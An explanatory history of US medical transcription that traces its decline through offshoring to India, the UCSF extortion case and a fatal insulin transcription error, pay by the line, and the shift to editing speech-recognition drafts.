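# The Decline of Medical Transcription: A Case of Staged Automation

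## How dictation became a typed medical record

Medical transcription is turning a doctor's spoken notes into a written report for the patient's file. A medical transcriptionist listens to a recording and types the report or, in later versions of the job, corrects a draft that software has made from the recording. In the United States, medical secretaries first did this work as part of their job. By the late 1990s it was a separate occupation with tens of thousands of workers, nearly all of them women. Their numbers have since fallen a long way, over more than two decades and through several technologies. Because the decline was slow and came in stages, it interests people who forecast how AI will affect work.

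The later stages overlapped, so the dates are approximate. From the late 1990s, American firms sent recordings to typists abroad. Back-end speech recognition, in which software drafts the report and a transcriptionist corrects it, arrived in the 2000s. By 2012, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* listed such editing as an ordinary duty alongside typing. Electronic health records (EHRs), the computer systems that hold a patient's notes and orders, came in the 2010s. So did medical scribes, who write the note during the visit, and front-end speech recognition, where doctors dictate straight into the record and fix the text themselves. At Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, some doctors switched to front-end speech recognition only around 2017. Ambient AI scribes, which record the conversation and draft the note with a language model, followed from about 2023.

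### One discharge summary

When a patient went home from an American hospital in the mid-1990s, the doctor had to dictate a discharge summary covering why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, and what should happen next. In earlier decades this meant going to an isolation booth in the medical record department, because a hospital often had only a handful of dictation machines, according to Dictation Therapy for Doctors' *How Have Computers Changed Dictation* (2007). With a digital dictation system, the doctor could instead dictate from any touch-tone phone after entering an access code.

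To make each recording identifiable, *How to be a supreme dictator* (Lowes, 2002), a guide for physicians, advised them to begin every dictation with the patient's name, spelled out, then the date of birth, the date of the visit, the record number and the spelled name of the referring doctor. The rest was a few minutes of speech. The 217 dictated notes in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) averaged 507 words and just under six minutes, which is a fair guide to length although they come from a later period.

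The transcriptionist heard the recording through a headset and stopped it with a foot pedal, which left both hands free to type. *Medical transcriptionists* (Shniper, 2001), written for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes her typing in a word processor and arranging the material into a set format as she went. If the doctor said "physical exam" and gave only the abnormal findings, she could insert a stored paragraph of normal ones with a few keystrokes. Earlier, when secretaries used typewriters, they typed through four to eight sheets of carbon paper, and adding a paragraph to the patient's history could mean retyping the whole report.

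When the transcriptionist could not make out a word, she played it again, and if that failed she left a blank. If the words were clear but looked wrong, such as an implausible dose, she flagged the passage or checked with the doctor. The report then went back to the doctor, who was supposed to read it, fill the blanks, correct it and sign it before it went into the permanent file. Transcriptionists told Lowes that many doctors treated reports as "dictated but not read", so for some reports the transcriptionist's check was the last one.

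Typing a dictated record often took less time than waiting for doctors to do their part. The body that accredits US hospitals wanted inpatient records complete within 30 days, and Walter Reed Army Medical Center in Washington often missed that deadline. Rowbotham (1991), in *An Investigation of the Medical Record Processing System*, traced the records through the hospital and found that a large portion of the time was spent waiting for a physician to do something. An earlier study of the same hospital had also blamed a shortage of transcriptionists. Doctors' review was still the slower step for the 217 notes mentioned above, which were dictated in 2016. The finished text came back in under four hours on average, and the doctors then took more than four days to review it.

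### What the record was for

A hospital like Walter Reed passed each patient among many specialists, some of whom would never see the patient again, and they used the file to tell one another what they had done. The file was also evidence in any legal action and the basis for payment. Walter Reed's treasurer could not send insurers the diagnostic detail they required until the record was complete, so a late record delayed payment. Rowbotham likened this to carrying interest-free debts for an indefinite period.

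What a doctor dictated also affected payment. As the sociologist Gary David put it in *2007 Medical Transcription Survey*, "Doctors themselves do not generate revenue; documents generate revenue." Notes with too little detail could force a doctor to bill under a lower-paying procedure code, and they were hard to defend if an insurer audited the claim. One rheumatologist told Lowes that he never dictated that a patient was "here for a scheduled appointment", because an insurer might conclude that the visit was unnecessary. Instead, he dictated that she had returned for re-evaluation of her arthritis.

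### What a transcriptionist had to know

Much of the typist's skill lay in working out words that she could not identify by sound alone. "Ilium", a bone in the hip, sounds the same as "ileum", a part of the small intestine. Xanax, for anxiety, sounds close to Zantac, for heartburn. Hypothyroidism and hyperthyroidism are opposite conditions whose names differ by one unstressed syllable. The typist could tell which word was meant only from the rest of the report, so she needed enough anatomy and pharmacology to follow it. Sometimes she had to supply the word herself. Relias Media's *Who teaches Dictation 101?* quotes a consultant who had told trainee podiatrists that if they did not recognise a patient's medicine, they should give the dose, the purpose and roughly what the name sounded like, and she would work out the drug.

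David's survey is the best evidence on what made transcription hard. It drew 3,809 responses in the second half of 2007, when the industry was already well into its next stage, and 39% of respondents belonged to the professional association, a far larger share than is plausible for the whole workforce. Half of respondents rated unclear speech a significant problem, compared with 31% for dictators who spoke English as a second language and 3% for regional American accents. Fewer than one in five said they never came across a wrong drug or dose in the dictation itself. David notes that these are impressions, and nobody had checked them against recordings.

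Transcriptionists worked faster and more accurately once they had developed an "ear" for a particular doctor, but 59% of the respondents typed for many doctors across several hospitals or practices, each with its own report formats. The usual minimum for accuracy was 98%, but employers disagreed about what counted as accurate. Some insisted on the doctor's exact words, while the professional association's guidelines allowed light editing for clarity and consistency. About half of respondents rarely or never heard how a doctor had resolved a passage they had flagged, which made it harder to learn from mistakes.

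### Fifteen tasks

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, breaks the job into 15 tasks and scores the importance of each out of 100. The table takes its tasks, in shortened form, and their scores from O*NET OnLine's *Medical Transcriptionists*. The grouping is an interpretation, and a few tasks could go in other groups.

| Kind of work | Task | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing and typing | Produce medical reports, correspondence and records | 94 |
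| | Transcribe dictation for histories, operations, discharge summaries and other reports | 91 |
| | Take dictation by shorthand, stenotype or headset | 87 |
| Judging and correcting | Identify mistakes and check with doctors | 94 |
| | Review and edit for spelling, grammar, clarity and terminology | 93 |
| | Distinguish homonyms and recognise inconsistencies | 91 |
| | Expand jargon and abbreviations | 90 |
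| | Decide what to include or leave out | 83 |
| Clerical | Return reports for review, signature and filing | 97 |
| | Set up and maintain medical files and databases | 91 |
| | Enter and retrieve data | 89 |
| | Receive patients, schedule appointments, maintain patient records (supplemental) | 88 |
| | Answer inquiries about the progress of cases (supplemental) | 85 |
| | Handle mail, insurance claims, filing and office machines | 83 |
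| | Screen telephone calls and visitors | 80 |

Only three of the fifteen are hearing and typing, but the scores measure importance, not hours. A typist paid by the line could spend nearly all day on those three and do the judging as she typed, so a machine able to type from speech might replace more of the job than that count implies.

The list also fits some workers much better than others. O*NET's current entry includes "Medical Scribe" among its job titles, and 96% of its respondents have face-to-face discussions every day. In David's survey, 72% worked mainly from home, where they did not greet patients or sort the mail. When a clinic sent its dictation out, the first two groups of tasks went with the recordings, and most of the third stayed with the front-desk staff.

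### Who employed them, and how they got a code

According to Shniper, about 40% of transcriptionists in 1999 worked in hospitals and another 40% in doctors' offices and clinics. The rest worked for laboratories, universities, staffing agencies and transcription companies, and a growing number typed at home as contractors. Those in doctors' offices often still answered phones and scheduled appointments too.

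Official statistics were slow to treat medical transcription as a separate occupation. The professional association, founded in 1978 as the American Association for Medical Transcription and later renamed the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), lobbied for a separate category from the start. AHDI's *U.S. Department of Labor Classification for Medical Transcriptionists* recounts that the 1980 federal classification grouped transcriptionists with court reporters and stenographers under clerical support. The revised classification of 2000 gave them their own code, 31-9094, after they responded in large numbers to a 1998 O*NET study. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* used the new code, with a definition that still mentioned the headset and foot pedal.

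The official employment series starts near the occupation's peak, with no comparable count for the typing-pool decades. It also covers only wage and salary jobs. Transcriptionists held close to 100,000 such jobs in 1999, and "many others" were self-employed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical transcriptionists* (2001).

### The line, the wage and the clock

Transcription was measured in lines, commonly of 65 characters, an industry standard the professional association had developed. Large hospitals mostly paid by the hour, while transcription companies and most contractors worked by the line. Some employers paid a base wage with a bonus for extra output. Shniper gives rates of 7 to 9 cents a line for employees on production pay and 12 to 13 cents for contractors, who had to cover their own expenses.

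At six characters a word, counting the space, a 507-word summary comes to about 47 lines, which earned an employee a little under $4 at 8 cents a line and a contractor about $6 at 13 cents. To match the 1999 median wage of $11.67 an hour, the employee had to type about 146 lines an hour, or some 32 words a minute by the usual typing convention of five characters to a word. The entry requirement for training courses was at least 45 words a minute. A beginner typing at that speed therefore had perhaps 30% of the hour left for replaying, looking things up and correcting, and a doctor who mumbled used up more of that time. Paying by the line instead of by the hour shifted most of the cost of bad dictation from the hospital to the typist. More than four in ten of David's respondents said quality did not count towards their pay or bonus.

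The line was less solid than it looked. The original standard counted the space bar, the shift key and formatting commands as characters, because practitioners feared that word processors would otherwise cost them credit for work they used to do by hand. Nobody could check such a count by eye, and the association withdrew its support in 1998, as Sullivan (2008), in *The Visible Black Character*, recalls. The AHIMA/MTIA Joint Task Force, in *A Standard Unit of Measure for Transcribed Reports* (2007), drawn from hospital record managers and transcription companies, ran one short letter through four counting methods:

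| Method | What counts | Lines in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Visible black character | Only marks the eye can see | 6.48 |
| ASCII line | Visible characters plus spaces and tabs | 7.57 |
| 65-character line | All of those plus keystrokes and formatting codes | 9.45 |
| Gross line | Any line with something on it | 20 |

The letter exaggerates the last figure because it is mostly addresses and half-empty lines, but ordinary reports had the problem too. By Sullivan's conversion, 8 cents a line when spaces are counted equals about 10 cents a line when they are not.

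Contracts also set a turnaround time, measured from the end of dictation to the return of the finished report. Kivi (2008), in *New Metrics Give Transcription a Jolt*, reports a survey of contracts in which the most common deadlines were 24 hours for a discharge summary, 12 for an operative report and 4 for radiology. Only 41% of respondents said that reports met the deadline at least 95% of the time. The targets had no clinical evidence behind them, and when Kivi asked record managers to explain theirs, they usually cited habit or what their doctors would tolerate.

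### Buying it from outside

When typists used typewriters, they had no common measure of output, and departments could not track a report. Digital systems counted characters and stamped times as a by-product of the work, so a hospital could compare its typists with those elsewhere. Geisinger Medical Center in Pennsylvania began reporting these data regularly in 1996. Its direct cost per line fell 13.8% that fiscal year, according to *Data reporting system saves $500,000 for center*. The same data could just as easily have shown that outside services cost less, but the transcription department's manager said in Relias Media's *Internal benchmarking paves way for medical transcription improvements* that the department had shown it could compete with them on cost.

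Many departments outsourced their transcription. According to MedQuist's *Form 10-K/A* for 1995, the annual filing of a large transcription company, hospitals did this to shed fixed overhead and staff costs and to get new technology without paying to develop it. MedQuist could send a recording to whoever was free in its network of more than 1,500 transcriptionists. Its software returned the finished report to the hospital's computer, and clients could check the status of any report at any time. The filing is partly a sales pitch, but other evidence supports the basic arrangement. Of the 59 healthcare providers who described their pricing to Bikman (2006), in *Medical Transcription Outsourcing*, 81% paid by the line.

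The one real drawback of distance was that a typist outside the hospital could not open the patient's chart, so a question that a colleague down the corridor might have settled in a minute became a flag or a blank for the doctor. Contracts specified lines, hours and an accuracy percentage, none of which depended on where the typist sat. In the 1990s about 1,500 companies, most of them small and local, competed on those terms, and some had begun to look for cheaper typists abroad.

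## Sending the typing overseas

In 1992, Indian-born doctors working in the United States founded one of the first companies to use typists in India for American dictation, according to *Offshoring of High-Value Functions* (Kshetri and Dholakia, 2010), a case study of the trade. Two American transcription companies, HealthScribe of Virginia and Heartland of Ohio, ran pilot projects in south India at about the same time. Little changed for the hospital, which was already sending its recordings to an outside company and getting finished text back by computer. That company could now forward the recordings to Bangalore. The connection was expensive at first, but the cost of sending audio to India and returning the documents fell by two-thirds between 1996 and 2000.

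In *Overseas Transcription* (Chavis, 2008), Terry Peteete, a Kansas businessman who used typists in both the United States and India, says the Indian government was encouraging companies to enter the business in 1996 and 1997. Training schools opened in towns across India and promised every trainee a job. By 2001 most of this first wave of companies had failed. *Medical Transcription*, in the Indian trade magazine Voice&Data, attributes the failures to owners who had no customers of their own, depended on American middlemen, undercut one another on price and sent back shoddy reports. By 2004 the industry had revived, with about 250 companies and close to 12,000 workers. Six of the companies, most of them with a strong American presence, took 75% of the revenue.

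India had 78% of the offshore market in 2006. The Philippines had about 1,200 transcriptionists in 2005 and, by its industry association's estimate, 10,000 in 2008. Pakistan, Ireland and several Caribbean countries also took some of the work.

### A recording's night in India

Kennedy (2003), in *IT-Enabled Services (A)*, describes how HealthScribe turned dictation into typed reports. The doctor spoke into a digital recorder and set it in a cradle, which uploaded the file to the company's private network. The company routed the file to a typist in the United States or to one of more than 1,500 in two centres in Bangalore. In Bangalore, one person typed the report, two editors reviewed it, and the text went back to Virginia. Bangalore was ten and a half hours ahead, so a report dictated in the afternoon could be ready the next morning.

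Other companies had no typing centre. Acusis, based in Pittsburgh, used several hundred typists who worked from home in southern India, according to *Acusis* (Mirchandani and Ehlich, 2013), a teaching case based on interviews with its managers. The company's software offered each file to the typist who ranked highest for that customer and, if the first was busy, passed it to the next one within 20 minutes. Typists therefore tended to get the same doctors again and could get used to how they spoke.

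The Globalist's *Outsourcing* (2004) profiled a small operator named Siva. He spent about $10,000 on eight computers and other equipment, hired two typists and a proofreader, and found seven doctors in America through his brother-in-law. The American server was often down during his working day, so he put a second server in his home and downloaded the recordings at night.

Acusis's managers said that Baptist Medical Center, a 500-bed hospital in Florida, had waited up to seven days for reports from its own typists and now got them back in 6 to 12 hours. But that compares Acusis with an in-house department that was far behind. American Medical News (2009) reported that KLAS, a firm that surveys hospitals about their suppliers, found little difference in turnaround time between offshore and American transcription companies. Most of the gain in speed probably came from using an outside company,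 wherever it was based. The time difference was a handicap when a hospital wanted a report back the same afternoon.

### Two checkers for every five typists

The Indian typists usually had a college degree, and many of Acusis's had some medical training, whereas most American typists had no general education beyond high school. But the Indians had less experience with the work and with American speech. Someone who had never heard the phrase "a ballpark number" could not easily pick it out of a mumbled recording. Indian companies trained their typists for about six months, compared with three or four in the United States, and then had several people work on each report.

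The Globalist visited one such company in a large south Indian city. It employed 60 typists, 70 proofreaders and 13 "super-proofers", and also checked the work of 137 typists at two local subcontractors. That made 83 checkers for 197 typists, or about two for every five. The typists had on average six months' experience of real work, the proofreaders two years and the super-proofers three to four.

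Reports often got another check in the United States. Under Spheris' *Services Agreement* (2005) with HealthScribe's Indian arm, the American company could proofread any report before the hospital saw it. When it did, the Indian staff had only half the turnaround time that the hospital's contract allowed. Reports had to exceed 98% accuracy 95% of the time, and none could fall below 95%.

Acusis counted three points for a critical error, such as a wrong medical word, and one for a minor error. A score of 98% allowed 20 points per thousand lines. For a discharge summary of 47 lines, the typical length worked out earlier, that is about one minor error per report, or one critical error in every three reports. The error rate is at most 0.2 per 100 words, not the two per 100 that 98% might suggest.

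The extra checking took a lot of labour. Peteete and Linda Yaniszewski, who ran a company that employed only Americans, both told Chavis that it took three people overseas to match one American typist. Kennedy puts the productivity of HealthScribe's Indian typists much higher, at about 75% of the American level. Kennedy's figure covers only typists, while the three-to-one ratio probably includes the people who checked the reports.

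### One line, in cents

The prices below come from different companies between about 2000 and 2008, so they illustrate a chain and do not describe any one contract. The last two rows are calculated from monthly wages at the company The Globalist visited ($128 for a typist, $162 for a proofreader, $280 for a super-proofer), assuming a 25-day month and Voice&Data's range of 200 to 750 lines a day.

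| Payment | Cents per line | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital to US transcription company | 10–12 | Mirchandani and Ehlich |
| US company to Indian company | 4–5 | The Globalist |
| Indian company to typist | about 1 (0.7–2.6) | calculated |
| Indian company to proofreaders | about 0.6 (0.4–1.5) | calculated |

The American company kept 5 to 8 cents a line, from which it paid for sales, software, transmission and any proofreading it did. If it had used an American employee at Shniper's 7 to 9 cents a line, it would have kept 1 to 5 cents. In India, typing and checking together cost less than 2 of the 4 to 5 cents paid for each line if the typist worked at a middling speed. With beginners who typed 200 lines a day, the cost rose to about 4 cents, which left almost nothing. This fits the complaint in Voice&Data that a new typist became productive only after a year.

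Kennedy's figures for HealthScribe also show that other costs offset part of the savings from lower wages. The company's Indian typists earned 20% of American pay and produced 75% as much, so typing a line cost about 27% of what it cost in the United States. With editors, buildings and the network included, a line cost 60% of the American figure.

An Indian company earned more per line if it could work without an American middleman. Siva's doctors paid him 10 cents a line, about twice what the larger company received. C-Bay, which became the largest offshore company, bought three American companies between 2002 and 2004, partly to get their customers.

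### How much of the work went abroad

Nobody counted how many lines were typed overseas, and estimates for the same period differ by up to a factor of ten. Relias Media's *Overseas medical transcription*, apparently from the late 1990s, cites an industry association head's estimate that under 2% of companies sent work overseas. For the years around 2004, Kshetri and Dholakia cite the professional association's estimate of 4–5% of all American transcription, and others of 8–10%. California Healthline's *San Francisco Chronicle Examines Privacy Issues Related to Outsourced Medical Records* (2004) reports that the *Chronicle* put the share at "as much as half". By 2008, the industry statistics that Chavis collected ranged from 15% to 40%. David Iwinski, Acusis's chief executive, thought the true figure was higher still, but his company's managers gave Mirchandani and Ehlich a split of 85% in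 the United States, 12% in Asia and the rest elsewhere.

Headcounts give a rough check for 2004. India had close to 12,000 people in the business, and the United States had 97,810 employed transcriptionists in May 2003. If the Indian workers were 75% as productive as the Americans, they would have produced about 8% of the two countries' combined output. If they were a third as productive, they would have produced about 4%. The *Chronicle*'s figure of one half is therefore very unlikely, even allowing for the Philippines and Pakistan.

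MedQuist, the largest American transcription company, sent 28% of its volume offshore in the last quarter of 2008 and 34% two years later, according to the *Form 10-K* for 2010 that it filed with the stock market regulator. American hospitals and clinics still did about half of all transcription themselves, so if other companies sent as much abroad as MedQuist did, around 14% of the national total went offshore in late 2008, at the bottom of Chavis's range.

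Hidden outsourcing could make the true figure higher. Iwinski said that some companies "quietly" outsourced while claiming to be based in the United States. They had a commercial reason to do this, because a number of hospitals preferred North American typists and some insisted on them. Other companies may not have known where their work went, because each subcontractor could pass a recording to another. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed the contractors and state agencies that run public health insurance. Many did not know whether their American suppliers had sent patients' data to someone else, according to Route Fifty's *CMS should tighten privacy of health data held by contractors* (2006).

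### Shortage or low pay

The industry defended offshoring mainly by arguing that America had too few typists. Chavis writes, without naming a source, that the workload grew by 20% a year while the workforce shrank by 10%. Nair (2007), the head of Spheris's Indian company, wrote that American typists had more work than they could do and that offshoring filled the gap. C-Bay's chief executive told Voice&Data that the company had never grown by taking jobs from Americans.

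All of these people sold offshore typing, so Yaniszewski, who did not, is a better witness. Around 1989 her company received a couple of hundred résumés a month, but by 2008 she had so much trouble hiring that she thought she might have to give up her all-American staff.

Peteete's explanation of the shortage weakens the defence, though. A full-time American typist brought in $50,000 to $60,000 a year in revenue and cost at least $30,000, which he said a family could hardly live on. Employers facing a shortage would normally have to raise pay. Relias Media reported that some people in the industry argued that overseas typing undercut pay and drove skilled typists into other work, which would make the shortage worse. One Oregon typist told the trade magazine For The Record in 2012 that she still earned 9 cents a typed line, the same as in the early 1990s. She is only one worker, and by then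 speech recognition was also holding pay down, but a long shortage should have raised her rate.

The 2009 KLAS survey gave overseas companies lower quality scores than American ones. Hospitals complained of missing words, bad grammar, misspellings and trouble with colloquial speech. A year earlier, Ian Wilson of SPi, which had typists in India and the Philippines, had told Chavis that established Indian companies matched American ones on quality. The customers' scores are better evidence than a supplier's claim, but they come from one survey and do not measure how often errors were dangerous.

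Privacy was the other worry, because American law was very hard to enforce against a typist abroad. Some hospitals in a KLAS report published by Longwoods recommended removing the patient's identifying details from a medical report before it left the country and matching them up again when it returned. The standard privacy addendum to the 2005 Spheris agreement prohibited sending patients' information outside the United States, which, read literally, barred the Indian company from receiving the recordings it had agreed to type.

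### An e-mail from Pakistan

On 7 October 2003 the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) Medical Center received an e-mail from Lubna Baloch, a typist in Pakistan it had never heard of. She threatened to post patients' records on the internet unless she got the money a man in Texas owed her, and attached files of UCSF doctors' dictation to prove she could.

California Healthline's *Transcriber Threatened To Post Medical Information From University of California-San Francisco*, drawing on the *Chronicle*'s reporting, describes how the recordings reached Baloch. UCSF had a contract with Transcription Stat, a company in nearby Sausalito that it had used for 20 years. Transcription Stat gave the work to Sonya Newburn in Florida, she sent it to Tom Spires in Texas, and he sent it to Baloch. UCSF and Transcription Stat both said they had not known that the work would go abroad.

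Newburn agreed to pay part of the $500 at stake, and the next day Baloch wrote to UCSF that she had destroyed the files. The hospital got no evidence that she had. It began rewriting its contracts to require transcription companies to give notice before using any subcontractor.

The sum was tiny, and there is no sign that any record reached the internet, but the case had a large effect on the trade. The chief executive of a Californian hospital that was negotiating with Acusis read about it and wanted to call off the talks. According to PLANSPONSOR, a state senator proposed a bill that would have barred anyone from sending Californian patients' information abroad.

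Similar threats followed. In 2004 two employees of Heartland in Bangalore threatened to release patients' data. According to Route Fifty's *VA IT security gaps extend to contractors* (2006), an official of the Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress that an offshore subcontractor in a pay dispute had threatened in 2005 to expose the records of 30,000 veterans. Some of the department's contractors had used typists in India and Pakistan without its approval.

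The UCSF and veterans' cases were both disputes over unpaid work in a chain of subcontractors. A typist at the end of such a chain had no contract with the hospital and little hope of suing an American for $500, so the files were her only leverage.

### Eight units typed as 80

Sharron Juno, a 59-year-old diabetic, left Thomas Hospital in Fairhope, Alabama, on 18 March 2008 for a rehabilitation facility. Her doctor dictated a discharge summary that included 8 units of Levemir, an insulin. The hospital's contractor, Precyse Solutions, had subcontracted the typing to Medusind Solutions in Mumbai and Sam Tech Datasys in New Delhi, and the typed summary listed 80 units.

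The doctor had not yet read or signed the summary. According to trial testimony reported in *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal* (Rubin, Russell and Cohn, 2013), a nurse preparing the orders for the rehabilitation facility could not get the original medication forms because the records department was scanning them. The nurse copied the dose from the unsigned summary onto an order form that carried the doctor's signature, so the mistake looked like a valid order. On 19 March the facility gave Juno 80 units. She went into cardiac arrest, never regained consciousness and died on 27 March.

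In December 2012 a jury found all the defendants negligent and awarded her family $140 million, double what their lawyer had recommended, according to Business Alabama's *Top Dollar Jury Awards*. One of the Indian companies had settled shortly before the verdict. Associated Press' *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012) reported that the hospital called the award excessive.

According to testimony, the hospital saved 2 cents a line by sending the work overseas, or 94 cents on a 47-line summary. Officials of the American company said that the Indian companies worked to American accuracy standards, but officials of the Indian companies testified that they did not. In PR Newswire's *Jury Holds Hospital & Transcription Company Responsible for Fatal Medication Error* (2012), the family's lawyers say that after Precyse's American reviewers criticised the Indian work, the company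 replaced them with reviewers overseas. That is one side's account, but if it is right, the company removed the check that was supposed to make up for inexperienced typists.

Offshore typing explains only part of this death. "Eight" and "eighty" sound alike to a typist anywhere, and the wrong dose reached the patient because staff used a report that no doctor had signed and nobody at either institution questioned it. The verdict doesn't show how common such errors were, offshore or at home, but it settled an argument between two lawyers in Relias Media's article. One, who defended hospitals, had predicted that an injured patient's lawyer would blame the hospital's wish to save money. The other, who sued hospitals, had replied that this would be very hard to prove.

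### What became of the Indian companies

By the time of the verdict, the offshore companies had bigger problems than lawsuits. The Indian trade body had once forecast 160,000 jobs in transcription and insurance claims by 2008, but Kshetri and Dholakia cite an Indian headcount of only 20,000 for transcription in 2007. The rupee then rose against the dollar, from more than 49 to the dollar in 2002 to fewer than 40 in December 2007. A line priced at 4.5 cents brought in about 2.2 rupees at the start of that period and 1.8 at the end, a fall of 18%. Voice&Data had put the profit margin of a large, well-run company at 15–18%. SPi said it made up the difference with automation and better processes. Iwinski expected the low-end companies to suffer most.

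Many companies merged or were sold. Spheris bought HealthScribe, and Spryance bought Heartland in 2006. *The Effects of the MedQuist/Spheris Merger* (Yeager, 2010) reports that Spheris went bankrupt in 2010 and that MedQuist and its majority shareholder, CBay, bought it for $116 million. CBay, spelled C-Bay in the 2004 accounts, had grown by sending American dictation to India, and it now controlled the largest transcription company in the United States.

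ValueNotes' *Medical transcription industry* (2006) quoted an estimate that most vendors already used speech recognition for almost 40% of their work, so their staff were increasingly correcting the software's drafts. At MedQuist, the share of volume that went through such software rose from 39% to 76% over two years, while its offshore share rose by only six percentage points. The company told investors that software and offshore labour had both cut its costs, and that the market price of transcription had also fallen. Kshetri and Dholakia expected software to take over the typing and some of the proofreading, and thought India would have to train more skilled editors to keep its advantage.

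Some Indian companies moved into remote scribing, writing notes for American doctors. By 2020 one of them, Physicians Angels, employed 500 remote scribes in India, and a Dallas doctor paid $14 an hour for one, according to Fortune (2020). Another, IKS Health, hired Indian doctors as scribes. Scribes who follow visits as they happen have to work through the Indian night to match American office hours.

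In *How technology enabled and destroyed a sunrise industry*, the Indian politician Tharoor (2023) says the transcription business has collapsed and blames software that types as the doctor speaks. The essay gives no job figures, and the scribing companies' headcounts do not show how many of their workers were once typists.

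## Software drafts and human editors

With back-end speech recognition, the doctor still dictates and signs the report, but the transcriptionist corrects a software draft instead of typing. Hospitals could adopt it without persuading doctors to work differently. In *Loud and Clear*, Gates (2007) quotes Cheryl Doudican, who ran the records department at Mercy Health Center in Oklahoma City, as saying that the doctors "don't even know it is happening". Front-end speech recognition, where doctors correct their own text, started more slowly. In 2004 a company that sold speech software estimated that fewer than 10% of doctors used it, according to American Medical News.

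Transcriptionists went from typing reports to correcting software drafts, and many had their pay per line cut by about half. The argument for the cut was that they would now finish twice as many lines, but most of the evidence suggests that they did not.

### How the software makes a draft

Early dictation software required speakers to pause after every word. By 1997, some products could follow speech at a normal pace, and a company that resold one of them claimed 97–99% accuracy, according to *Continuous speech transcription* (1997).

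Such software cuts the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and measures the sound in each. It then uses two statistical models to find the most likely string of words. The acoustic model estimates how likely a given string is to produce those sounds. The language model estimates how common that string is, based on a large collection of earlier text. The software multiplies the two estimates and picks the string W with the highest score, P(sounds | W) × P(W).

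Suppose a doctor mumbles something that could be "groin mass" or "grown mass". To use invented numbers, the acoustic model might score "grown" higher by 3 to 2. If "groin mass" is 50 times as common as "grown mass" in hospital reports, the combined score is about 33 to 1 for "groin", and the draft comes out right. A language model built from newspapers would give "groin" a much smaller advantage, so medical products used models built from medical reports.

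The language model is little help when the wrong words are as ordinary as the right ones. "8 units" and "80 units" of insulin, the pair behind the death in Alabama, are both normal in a report. So are "a 17-year-old" and "a 70-year-old", which the software mixed up in one of the 217 notes from 2016 that Li Zhou and colleagues studied in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. The software also made less plausible errors. In another of those notes it wrote "grown mass" for "groin mass", and the mistake remained after the doctor signed.

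Doctors who dictate to a typist rarely say punctuation or headings aloud, so the software also had to predict where these belonged. Editors corrected both along with the words.

### Fifty reports per doctor

A model adapted to one doctor does better on that doctor's speech than a model built from many people's speech. *The Voice Model* (2013) describes how a product called AutoScript adapted to each doctor. A transcriptionist first typed the doctor's reports as usual, while the software compared each recording with the finished text. After about an hour and a half of audio and 50 reports, the software had a model for that doctor and that type of report, and began to produce drafts.

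Those figures imply reports of under two minutes each, well below the average of nearly six minutes in the 2016 sample. At that average, a doctor would supply almost five hours of audio in 50 reports. A doctor who dictated once a week would take about a year to reach 50, and a transcriptionist would type every report until then.

Some doctors never qualified for software drafts. *The Voice Model* reports that people who spoke in a disorganised or inconsistent way might always need full typing, while an organised speaker with a thick accent could still get usable drafts. This is probably because a model can adapt to a consistent accent, but has no stable pattern to adapt to when a doctor restarts sentences and changes the order of the report each time. Kivi (2018), in *Let's Do the Math*, estimates that most national transcription companies put at least 85% of their volume through back-end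 speech recognition. Typists got the rest, mainly recordings from doctors whose drafts had too many errors to be worth correcting. These recordings were also the slowest to type.

Transcriptionists therefore supplied the software's training material, first by typing the initial reports and then by correcting the drafts. A finished report does not exactly match what the doctor said, because a good typist tidies the grammar, moves findings under the right heading and inserts standard paragraphs. In *Roles and Value of Healthcare Documentation Specialists and Equitable Compensation Practices*, the transcriptionists' association AHDI says that the software works best when someone transcribes the dictation without major restructuring, and that with heavy reformatting a doctor's speech takes longer to qualify for drafts.

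Some hospitals changed their editing rules accordingly. In *Shifting Gears* (Chavis, 2007), Jefferson Howe, who helped manage records at Maine Medical Center, said his editors let a comma stand where the doctor had dictated a verb, as in "heart sounds, normal", if the meaning was the same. They called this the "Chevy" version of a report, as opposed to the "Cadillac". Howe said that fuller editing cost too much, and that unless all the editors made the same corrections, the software had no consistent pattern to follow and could not improve.

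Companies paid editors by the line for corrected reports and nothing extra for using those reports to train the software. Anne Collins, who managed a large hospital transcription department in Orlando, Florida, describes a harsher practice in Eramo (2012), *MTs Seek a Fair Shake*. She says companies often recruited Americans to edit until the software had adapted to a doctor's voice, then sent the work offshore, where correcting the improved drafts was cheaper. Collins was not describing her own employer, and at MedQuist, the largest company, software use grew much faster than the offshore share, which suggests that this was not the main pattern there.

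### At the editor's desk

The editor plays the recording while reading the draft on the screen, stopping to fix errors. Doudican says her staff still listened to the whole dictation, and that the software captured from 20% to nearly 100% of the words, depending on the doctor.

Editors have to listen to the dictation, which limits how much time a draft can save. The notes in Zhou's sample averaged 5 minutes 46 seconds of dictation and about 47 lines, and the drafts averaged nearly 38 errors each. A typist working at 150 lines an hour, a standard minimum in the industry, would need about 19 minutes for such a note. To double her output by editing a draft instead, she would have to finish in 9 minutes 24 seconds. If she listened at the speed the doctor spoke, she would have about 3 minutes 40 seconds left for 38 corrections, or less than six seconds each, including the time to open and close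 the file. At 240 lines an hour, which Kivi considers the top of the realistic range, she would have nine to ten seconds per correction. Faster playback or more accurate drafts would give her more time for each one.

The same arithmetic explains why the fastest typists gained least. The doctors in the sample spoke at 88 words a minute, or about 105 by the usual typing convention. Someone who typed 100 words a minute could nearly keep up with the doctor, so a software draft saved her hardly any time. Jill Devrick, a former president of the transcriptionists' association, writes in 3M Health Information Systems' *Twenty Years of Transcription* that it was "ridiculous" to tell someone who typed that fast she had a productivity problem.

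Many editors found the new work more mentally tiring but easier on their hands. Marion Rathbone, who had typed for 30 years, told Chavis that she produced more and that her hands and arms hurt less, though she had to concentrate harder on the text. Transcriptionists at Jordan Hospital in Massachusetts said they tended to be "on autopilot" when they typed but not when they edited, according to Gates. Collins told Eramo that it was easy for mistakes to get through. The head of the association said transcriptionists commonly found it easier to type a report from start to finish than to make many edits in one.

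For *Understanding the work of medical transcriptionists in the production of medical records*, Garcia, David and Chand (2010) interviewed transcriptionists about how they turned dictation into accurate records. The researchers concluded that transcriptionists relied on several kinds of skill that the software of the time lacked.

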